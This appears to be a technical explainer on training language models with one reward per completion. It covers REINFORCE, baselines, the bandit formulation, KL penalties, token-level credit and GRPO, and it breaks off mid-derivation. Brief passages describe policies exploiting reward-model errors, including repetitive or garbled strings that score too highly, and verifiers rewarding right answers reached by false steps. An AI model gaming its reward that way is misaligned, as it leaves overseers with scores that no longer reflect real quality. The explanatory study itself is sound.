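# Training language models on one reward per completion: the bandit formulation and its credit-assignment limits

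## How is a language model trained on one score for a finished answer?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text, and then usually to imitate written examples of good answers. They train many models further with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it did. In this stage, the model writes a complete answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns that answer a single number as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model gets no correct answer to copy and no scores for individual tokens.

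In *Training LLMs using RL*, Feng compares the procedure to teaching a fifth-grader mathematics by marking only her final answer. Nobody reads her working or gives partial credit. After each mark, a surgeon slightly adjusts every neuron in her brain, making her more likely to repeat what she just wrote if the answer was right and less likely to if it was wrong. Models trained in much this way have reached expert level on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

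### Writing an answer, token by token

At each step the network takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

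A rule that gives each possible next move a probability is, in reinforcement learning, a policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The whole text that it writes in reply to a prompt, reasoning included, is the completion, and a completion sampled during training is a rollout. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

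$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Products of this kind shrink quickly. If every token of a 1,000-token completion had probability 0.99, the completion as a whole would have a probability of about 0.00004. Training on a finished answer therefore means shifting probability among an enormous number of texts, each of them individually improbable.

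### Two sources of the score

For qualities that people recognise but can't write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone, the score comes from a reward model. This is a second network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training data are human choices: people read two completions of the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring completion $y_c$ to completion $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

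$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}}$$

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Developers fit the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Since only the gaps matter, the scores have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them would leave the probabilities unchanged.

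For tasks with checkable answers, the score can come from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known result or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A verifier doesn't rely on an estimate of human preferences, but it's available only where someone can write the check. The mathematics of the update is the same for either kind of score, and *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) treats the two together. Below, $R(x, y)$ denotes the score from either source.

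### The REINFORCE gradient

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the average score the policy would earn over all prompts in the training set and all completions it might write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(x, y) \right]$$

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises such a quantity fastest. But the reward comes from outside the policy, often from a program that outputs only 0 or 1, and there is no way to differentiate it with respect to $\theta$. The parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities of the completions. For a single prompt (dropping $x$ from the notation), that gives

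$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$$

The sum runs over every completion the model could write, so nobody can compute it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) count about $10^{94}$ possible sentences of twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. The learner tries one of them.

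The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this into the sum puts the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ back in front of each term, and a sum weighted by the policy's own probabilities is an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

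Sampling a few completions now suffices for an estimate. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the estimate from one completion is

$$\hat{g} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token of the completion more likely at its position. Training multiplies every term by the same score.

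This is the REINFORCE estimator, the simplest policy gradient method. Williams (1992) introduced it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average update points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward. Individual updates may point in other directions, and the method may not reach the best policy. Williams noted that even with only two possible actions, a simple algorithm of this family always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

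Much of the practical work goes into making the estimate less noisy, and the oldest device for that is a baseline, a number $b$ subtracted from the reward. Suppose every completion scores between 90 and 100. Plain REINFORCE pushes up whatever it happens to sample, good or poor, and relies on the good ones getting a slightly harder push. Subtracting 95 makes below-average completions go down instead. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient where it was, because the term it adds averages to zero:

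$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities sum to 1, a constant, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument requires that $b$ not depend on the completion whose reward it is subtracted from; otherwise $b$ could not move outside the sum. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017), a paper on machine translation, used the average reward so far as the baseline. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common method for training reasoning models, uses the average score of several completions of the same prompt.

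### Three answers worked through

Take the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" and imagine a model that can give only three answers: "54" with probability 0.5, "56" with probability 0.3 and "58" with probability 0.2. A verifier gives 1 to "56" and 0 to the others, so the expected reward is 0.3. Suppose also that the model has one adjustable logit per answer. For a softmax, the gradient of the expected reward on each logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the expected reward:

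- "54": 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15
- "56": 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21
- "58": 0.2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.06

The learner samples one answer and estimates these numbers from it, since computing them exactly would require scoring all three answers.

| Sampled answer | Chance of sampling it | Estimate on the logits of 54, 56, 58 without a baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.15, +0.09, +0.06 |
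| 56 | 0.3 | −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 | −0.35, +0.49, −0.14 |
| 58 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.15, +0.09, −0.24 |
| Weighted average | | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 |

Both columns average to the true gradient. Without the baseline, seven samples in ten produce no update and the rest produce a large one. The baseline reduces the variance of the estimate, summed over the three logits, from about 0.164 to 0.079. Some noise remains because a sample of "54" raises the logit of "58", which is also wrong, and only other samples correct this. One step along the true gradient with a step size of 1 raises the probability of "56" from 0.30 to about 0.37.

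A real model computes logits for tokens, not for whole answers, and it computes them from parameters that all answers share. An update that favours one completion therefore also changes the probabilities of others, on this prompt and on different ones. This is how training on some problems can help with problems outside the training set.

### What a target provides and a score does not

Supervised training, the method of the earlier stages, increases $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$, where $y^*$ is a supplied text, so every position has exactly one target token. If the supplied answer in the example were "56", the gradient on the logits would be −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 every time, the same as in the table's row for a sampled "56" without a baseline. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 therefore trains the model to imitate its own output, and the reward determines which outputs it imitates.

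Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a model trained on supplied text learns to continue other people's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Training on rollouts removes that mismatch but gives the model less information. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a translation system that receives a rating learns how good its translation was, but not where the mistakes are or what a correct version looks like.

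Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices were responsible for an outcome. Williams found that REINFORCE is especially slow when a single reward comes at the end of a sequence of steps, because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". If a 2,000-token solution fails because of one wrong sign, the update makes all 2,000 tokens less likely, including the correct ones.

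Sparse reward and delayed reward have different causes, though discussions of the subject often confuse them. Reward is sparse when it is rarely informative, as when a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and scores 0 on the rest. It is delayed when it arrives long after the choice that earned it. A very hard multiple-choice question with thousands of options and a one-token answer gives sparse reward with no delay. If a reward model always grades a long essay on a fine scale, the reward is delayed but not sparse. A long proof that almost always fails has both problems.

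Sparse reward and delayed reward need different remedies. Sparse reward is manageable mostly because the policy has already been trained extensively on text and puts a fair share of its probability on sensible answers. Kreutzer and colleagues needed such a warm start for translation, although simpler tasks had allowed learning from scratch. Delayed reward is a problem even for a model with this training. Nguyen and colleagues first tried a method in which a second network, a critic, estimates the value of each possible next word. It had worked in an earlier study that supplied reference translations and a reward after every word. With one rating at the end and no references, they could not get reasonable results from it, so they switched to a critic with the easier task of predicting the final rating from the words so far.

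### Staying close to a reference model

Training a model to raise a score also trains it to exploit the score's errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy on the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

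The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own completions of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference does:

$$J_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

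The penalty is heaviest where the policy gives high probability to texts that are very unlikely under the reference model, such as the repetitive or garbled strings that a reward model sometimes scores too highly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each completion by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the arithmetic example, the optimal probability of "56" is 1 without a penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.54 at $\beta = 1$, 0.76 at $\beta = 0.5$, and above 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$.

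A strong penalty therefore also limits how far a model can learn from a correct score. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty; Lambert's examples include Magistral and Skywork OR-1. They argue that a verifier is harder to over-optimise than a reward model, and that a model needs freedom to explore during a long training run.

### From 1992 to reasoning models

Williams described the method for small networks of random units, decades before anyone could apply it to fluent text. Machine translation was an early testing ground. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a system using only a score for the one translation it proposed, without showing it a reference translation. The word "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that pays out after a single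 pull. A year later, Kreutzer and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They adapted a French-to-English model from parliamentary proceedings to TED talks and gained 5.89 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. The scores in these experiments were simulated from references hidden from the learner. Nguyen and colleagues simulated coarse, erratic and biased ratings modelled on those of human judges, and their system still improved.

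Learning from actual human judgements developed alongside this. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips of Atari play. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace how this approach was then applied to language. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose among four completions in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used pairwise choices to improve summaries in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed with small changes. Cai finds no marked algorithmic difference between the translation systems of 2017 and this later training, but the models had become far larger and better prepared.

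Verifiers became central to this kind of training in late 2024. Several groups had already rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code when the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, which gave the practice its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute used it on about 10,000 prompts to refine the model at the end of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the method a much larger role. Its model DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length through large-scale training on problems with checkable answers. According to Lambert, this took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the initial training of the underlying model. The method's share of training compute has since grown. By 2026 some developers were using it to train a separate specialist for each field, then combining the specialists' skills in one model by having them judge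 its rollouts token by token.

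## Why does a single final score make text generation a bandit problem?

When the only reward is a score for the finished text, the gradient is the same whether we treat the text as a sequence of choices or as a single choice in a bandit problem. This holds even for a model that writes a thousand-token solution. The slot-machine comparison looks less apt there than for a system that gets one rating per translated sentence, because the model makes a thousand choices in a row and reinforcement learning has a standard framework for such sequences.

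### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the version for text. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next token. The transition appends the token to the prefix, and generation ends when the model draws the end-of-text token. The reward is the score $R(x, y)$ for that last step and zero for every earlier step.

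This MDP is unusual because appending a token always has the same result, whereas a robot's foot may slip or a game opponent may make an unexpected move. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy's sampling, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The prefix also records every earlier choice, so two different routes never lead to the same state. The process forms a tree with the prompt at its root and a finished completion at the end of each branch.

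### The same return at every position

Reinforcement learning usually weights an action by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the completion has $T$ tokens, the return from position $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k = 0 + \dots + 0 + R(x, y) = R(x, y)$$

The answer doesn't depend on $t$: the first token and the last have the same return. A token-level policy gradient multiplies each token's term by its own return, which gives

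$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient for a policy that chooses the whole completion as a single action. The two sides are equal for every sample as well as on average, so a program that treats each token as an action would compute the same update from the same rollout as one that treats the completion as an action.

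The problem can therefore be described without the intermediate states, as a contextual bandit, in which the learner makes one choice per situation, receives one reward for it and takes no later steps. Here the situation is the prompt, each possible completion is an arm (an available choice), and the score is the reward. The model generates the completion token by token, but the whole completion counts as one choice. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023), the main appeal of this view is that the learner has no unknown environment to explore, which allows simpler algorithms.

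### Why uniform credit is right on average

Giving every token the same weight looks like a claim that every token contributed equally, but the method assumes no such thing. Let $V(s)$ be the prefix value, the expected score if the current policy continues from prefix $s$, and let $Q(s, a)$ be the expected score after it has also written token $a$. The difference $Q(s, a) - V(s)$ is the token's own advantage. Now average the REINFORCE term for position $t$ over everything the policy might write after that position. The score turns into its expectation, $Q$:

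$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last step applies the baseline argument to each prefix separately, since $V(s_t)$ is constant for a given prefix. Uniform credit is therefore unbiased, meaning it has the same expected gradient as perfect token-by-token credit.

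Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B with probability 1/2, and the reward is 1 for AA and 0 otherwise. The prefix value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after A and 0 after B, so a first token of B rules out any reward, whatever follows. With a baseline of 0.25, uniform credit still gives both tokens of BA an advantage of −0.25, even though the second had no effect on the reward. The completion BB is equally likely, and its second token also gets −0.25. BA samples lower the probability of A after B and BB samples raise it by lowering that of B, so the two effects cancel on average. Any single update still includes the unwarranted penalty, which adds noise to training.

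### Where the identity fails

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Under the general return formula in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), a final score $R$ would contribute $\gamma^{T-t} R$ to the return at token $t$, so it would count less for earlier tokens. In a 1,000-token completion with $\gamma = 0.999$, the first token would get about 37% of the last token's weight.

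That formula omits a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ on token $t$, which is needed to maximise the discounted score $\gamma^{T-1} R$. With both factors included, their product is the same for every token, so the problem is again a bandit, with a reward that falls as the answer gets longer. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, show that mixing discounted and undiscounted formulas puts extra weight on later tokens, whereas they expect a discount to emphasise early ones. Lambert notes that most implementations avoid the issue by setting $\gamma = 1$.

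Rewards given during generation also make returns differ between tokens. Suppose a program awards 0.2 points as soon as the model has opened its answer in the required format. The returns for tokens up to that point include the 0.2, and the returns for later tokens don't. A bandit learner would credit all of them with the total. Individual updates then differ, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected gradients are the same. At a given prefix, the rewards already earned are a fixed number, so they act as another baseline.

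The penalty for moving away from the reference model is the most common case, because the log-ratio that it measures is a sum over tokens. Lambert describes three ways of handling it:

- The leave-one-out variant of REINFORCE (RLOO), which compares each completion with others for the same prompt, adds up the penalties and subtracts the total from the score. This keeps the bandit form.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains a critic alongside the policy, subtracts each token's penalty at that token, so returns differ by position.
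- GRPO usually keeps one advantage for the whole completion and puts the penalty in a separate term of the training objective.

Large training systems can also depart from the bandit formulation in a less visible way. One program generates completions with an old policy while another computes updates to a new one, and the two policies differ slightly because of numerical differences or delays. Trainers correct for this by weighting samples by their probability under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Han and Hu show that a single ratio for the whole completion gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, while separate ratios for each token target a substitute objective. That objective corrects the choice of token at each prefix but still weights prefixes by how often the old policy produced them. However, the whole-completion ratio is the product of its tokens'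 ratios, so small differences compound. If every token's ratio were 1.01, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, and one such sample could dominate a batch. When the two policies are identical, all ratios are 1 and the choice of ratio makes no difference.

The bandit description also assumes that the model writes the whole text itself. *SeeUPO*, a 2026 paper on multi-turn agents, applies the bandit reduction only to single-turn tasks. It treats multi-turn tasks as standard MDPs because part of each new state is an unpredictable reply from a user or a tool.

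### A bandit whose arms are related

In a textbook bandit, pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so a player has to try each of them. A language model has too many possible completions for that. Training still works because completions share prefixes and a single set of parameters produces all of them, so an update from one completion's reward also changes the probabilities of others.

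The two-token model shows the effect of shared prefixes. If it has a separate pair of logits at each prefix and samples AA, one REINFORCE step of size 1 without a baseline raises the probability of AA from 0.25 to 0.53. AB falls only to 0.20 because it shares the rewarded first token, while BA and BB fall to 0.13 each. In a bandit with four unrelated logits, the same step would raise AA to 0.48 and lower the other three to 0.17 each. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with unreliable verifiers, builds on such relationships between completions by grouping them into good and bad modes and treating each mode as an arm.

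Because the transition is known and exact, someone training a language model can restore any prefix and sample several continuations from it, whereas a gambler can't return to the middle of a slot machine pull.

### The best policy assigns credit token by token

The bandit view might suggest that the solution has no structure below the level of the completion. The optimum under the KL penalty, so far only stated, shows otherwise. To derive it, fix a prompt, drop it from the notation, and define

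$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the penalised objective cancels the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

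The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The expectation in the second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

So far this is pure bandit reasoning. To find the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to the next token, let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the completions that the reference model would write from prefix $s$. The probability of token $a$ after $s$ is the share of the probability passing through $s$ that continues through $a$:

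$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{Z(s, a)}{Z(s)}$$

With $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$, this becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The left-hand side measures how much more likely a token is under the best policy than under the reference model. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the amount by which adding it raises $V^*$. $V^*$ gives more weight to good continuations than the ordinary prefix value does, because the best policy is more likely to produce them. Summed over a completion, the advantages telescope to $R(y)$ minus $V^*$ at the start.

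If the two-token model is the reference and $e^{1/\beta} = 3$ ($\beta$ is about 0.91), then $Z$ is 3 for AA and 1 for the other completions, so it is 2 after A, 1 after B and 1.5 at the start. The probability of a first A rises from 1/2 to 1/2 × 2/1.5 = 2/3. Given a first A, the probability of a second rises from 1/2 to 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. The probability of AA therefore rises from 0.25 to 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. The bandit formula gives the same result directly, as 0.25 × 3/1.5 = 0.5.

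| Completion | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability | Credit to first token | Credit to second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| AB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | +0.26 | −0.63 |
| BA | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.37 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.37 | 0 |

The credits in the table are the values of $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The three failures have the same score and the same probability under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, but the negative credit falls on the second token of AB and on the first token of BA and BB. One score per completion was enough to determine these credits because different completions share their opening tokens.

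*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) developed this token-level reading for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of completions in which people preferred one to the other, without fitting a separate reward model. The original derivation of DPO used the bandit formula for $\pi^*$. *From r to Q* rederived DPO in the token-level MDP and showed that a language model's logits are always the optimal $Q$ values for some reward function. The log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and its reference can then serve as a score for each token.

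Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores flagged both false statements and were almost unchanged elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative result that calls for a larger study. The mathematics describes an optimal policy, and a model trained on limited comparisons may be some way from optimal.

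### Whole completions against tokens in 2024

When PPO was the standard algorithm for learning from human preferences, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested in *Back to Basics* whether treating tokens as actions had any practical benefit. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to act as helpful and harmless assistants (HH), and used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with existing answers. The token-level policy gradient used a learned baseline for each prefix, while whole-completion REINFORCE subtracted a running average of past rewards. RLOO sampled four completions per prompt.

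| Method | What counts as an action | Win rate, TL;DR (Pythia) | Win rate, HH (Pythia) | Win rate, HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Completion | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | Completion | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison, and they differ by 0.3 to 3 points. The gap is small, as expected from the identity, because both methods estimate the same gradient and differ mainly in their baselines. PPO departs further from the identity because it partly replaces the actual final score with its critic's predictions. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO used those predictions, the reward was highest with none and fell steadily as PPO used them more. PPO also clips updates that would move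 the policy too far, but fewer than 5% of the terms in a batch reached the limit, and removing the clipping did no harm.

Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modelling partial completions is unnecessary for this kind of training. They attributed the success of the simpler methods to pretraining, which concentrates the model's probability on a few sensible tokens and so makes updates less erratic than in other areas of reinforcement learning. The whole-completion methods also kept one fewer model in memory. The evidence is narrow, though. On the HH task, Llama models wrote about 47 tokens per answer after REINFORCE training and 61 after RLOO with four samples, which leaves little room for the value of a prefix to change. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, so some of its deficit may come from a run that went wrong rather than from treating each token as an action.

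### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, draw a more critical conclusion from the bandit equivalence. They trace the equivalence to two assumptions in the usual formulation: that a state is only the list of actions so far, and that the final reward is split evenly across the tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, GRPO reduces to filtered supervised training, in which a model samples answers, a verifier sorts them and the model trains on the results. They infer that such training may refine abilities the model already has without adding new ones. They also blame the even split, combined with scaling by length, for answers growing longer during training.

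The derivation removes the KL penalty from GRPO's objective and assumes no update reaches the clipping limit. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so it can be factored out of the sum over tokens. If scores are 0 or 1, all correct answers to a prompt have the same positive weight and all wrong answers have the same negative weight, apart from scaling by length. The update raises the log-probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

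To test the equivalence, Samineni and colleagues replaced GRPO's weights with equal ones for correct and wrong answers, and also tried training on only one kind. They used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second column gives the baseline that turns a score of 0 or 1 into the weights used.

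| Training | Equivalent baseline | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.67% | 0.09% |
| GRPO | Average score of the group | 78.24% | 71.43% |
| Correct and wrong answers, equal weights | 1/2 | 76.37% | 65.89% |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 74.98% | 53.57% |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 76.04% | 0.00% |

On GSM8K the methods score similarly, even with larger models. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO reached 92.1% and the equal-weight version 91.5%. The gaps are wider on Countdown, where GRPO leads the equal-weight version by 5.5 points and training on correct answers alone by 18. On the same task with a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, however, the correct-only version scored higher, at 44.01% against 37.73%.

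The second column also shows why the equivalence proves less than the paper's title implies. Subtracting 1/2 from a score of 0 or 1 leaves equal and opposite weights, so the "supervised" method that trains on both correct and wrong answers is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline. Training on correct answers alone corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training on wrong answers alone to a baseline of 1. Discarding prompts on which all samples get the same score changes only the size of each prompt's expected update. For any one prompt, the expected updates of all these methods point in the same direction, so the large gaps between them on Countdown must come from noise and the effect of many finite steps. Training on wrong answers alone is especially vulnerable to these effects when a model solves fewer than one problem in a thousand, because probability taken from one wrong answer goes mostly to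 other wrong answers.

Listing past actions in the state doesn't by itself make a problem trivial. In chess against a program that always gives the same reply to the same moves, the state could also be the list of moves, with a single reward at the end, yet some positions are clearly better than others. Every token gets the full final score because that score is its sampled return, a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected return, so equal weights aren't an additional assumption.

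GRPO and its relatives give up a baseline that depends on the prefix. They subtract the same number at every position in a prompt's completions, even after a step that has ruined the solution or nearly completed it. A critic could supply a different number at each prefix without changing the expected gradient. Using one brought no gain in the experiments of Samineni and colleagues, where PPO, which has a critic, scored 91.8% with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, slightly below GRPO. But GSM8K is a weak test of a critic, because it consists of grade-school problems that the model already solved 65% of the time before training.

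He and colleagues start from almost the same mathematics and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. Their theorem states that the score alone then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the true token rewards would produce. The proof adds the rewards already earned to each token's return, which makes every return equal the total score. The added rewards are constant for a given prefix, so the expected gradient does not change. GRPO and RLOO therefore have what He and colleagues call the capability of token-level modelling, even though both methods give all tokens the same weight.

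"Capability" here means only that the estimate is unbiased. The same paper shows that the expected score from the current prefix is a near-optimal baseline for reducing the noise. GRPO's prompt-level baseline is the special case for the first token. He et al. therefore expect methods that estimate prefix values well to give smoother updates than GRPO, which fits poorly with their title's claim that response-level rewards are all one needs.

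The theorem also requires the score to equal the sum of the token rewards. If a solution contains a false step but still reaches the right number, a verifier that checks only the number returns 1. That score includes no deduction for the false step, so scoring more solutions with that verifier won't show that the step should have been penalized.

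## How does group-relative policy optimisation turn final scores into updates?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average score to estimate how well the model usually does on that prompt. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources because it has no critic. PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token of an answer earns a score.

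### From scores to advantages

For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $G$ completions $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and a verifier or reward model gives each one a score $R_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

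The result is the advantage of completion $y_i$, and GRPO copies it to every token of that completion.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score $\mu$ is 0.25. When all scores are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, here about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

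The group mean includes the completion's own score, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the completion it is applied to. RLOO keeps to the rule by averaging only the other scores:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

In the example, for a correct answer, one of the other seven is also correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

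The breach turns out to be harmless. The group's total score is $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing this by $G$ to get the mean shows that

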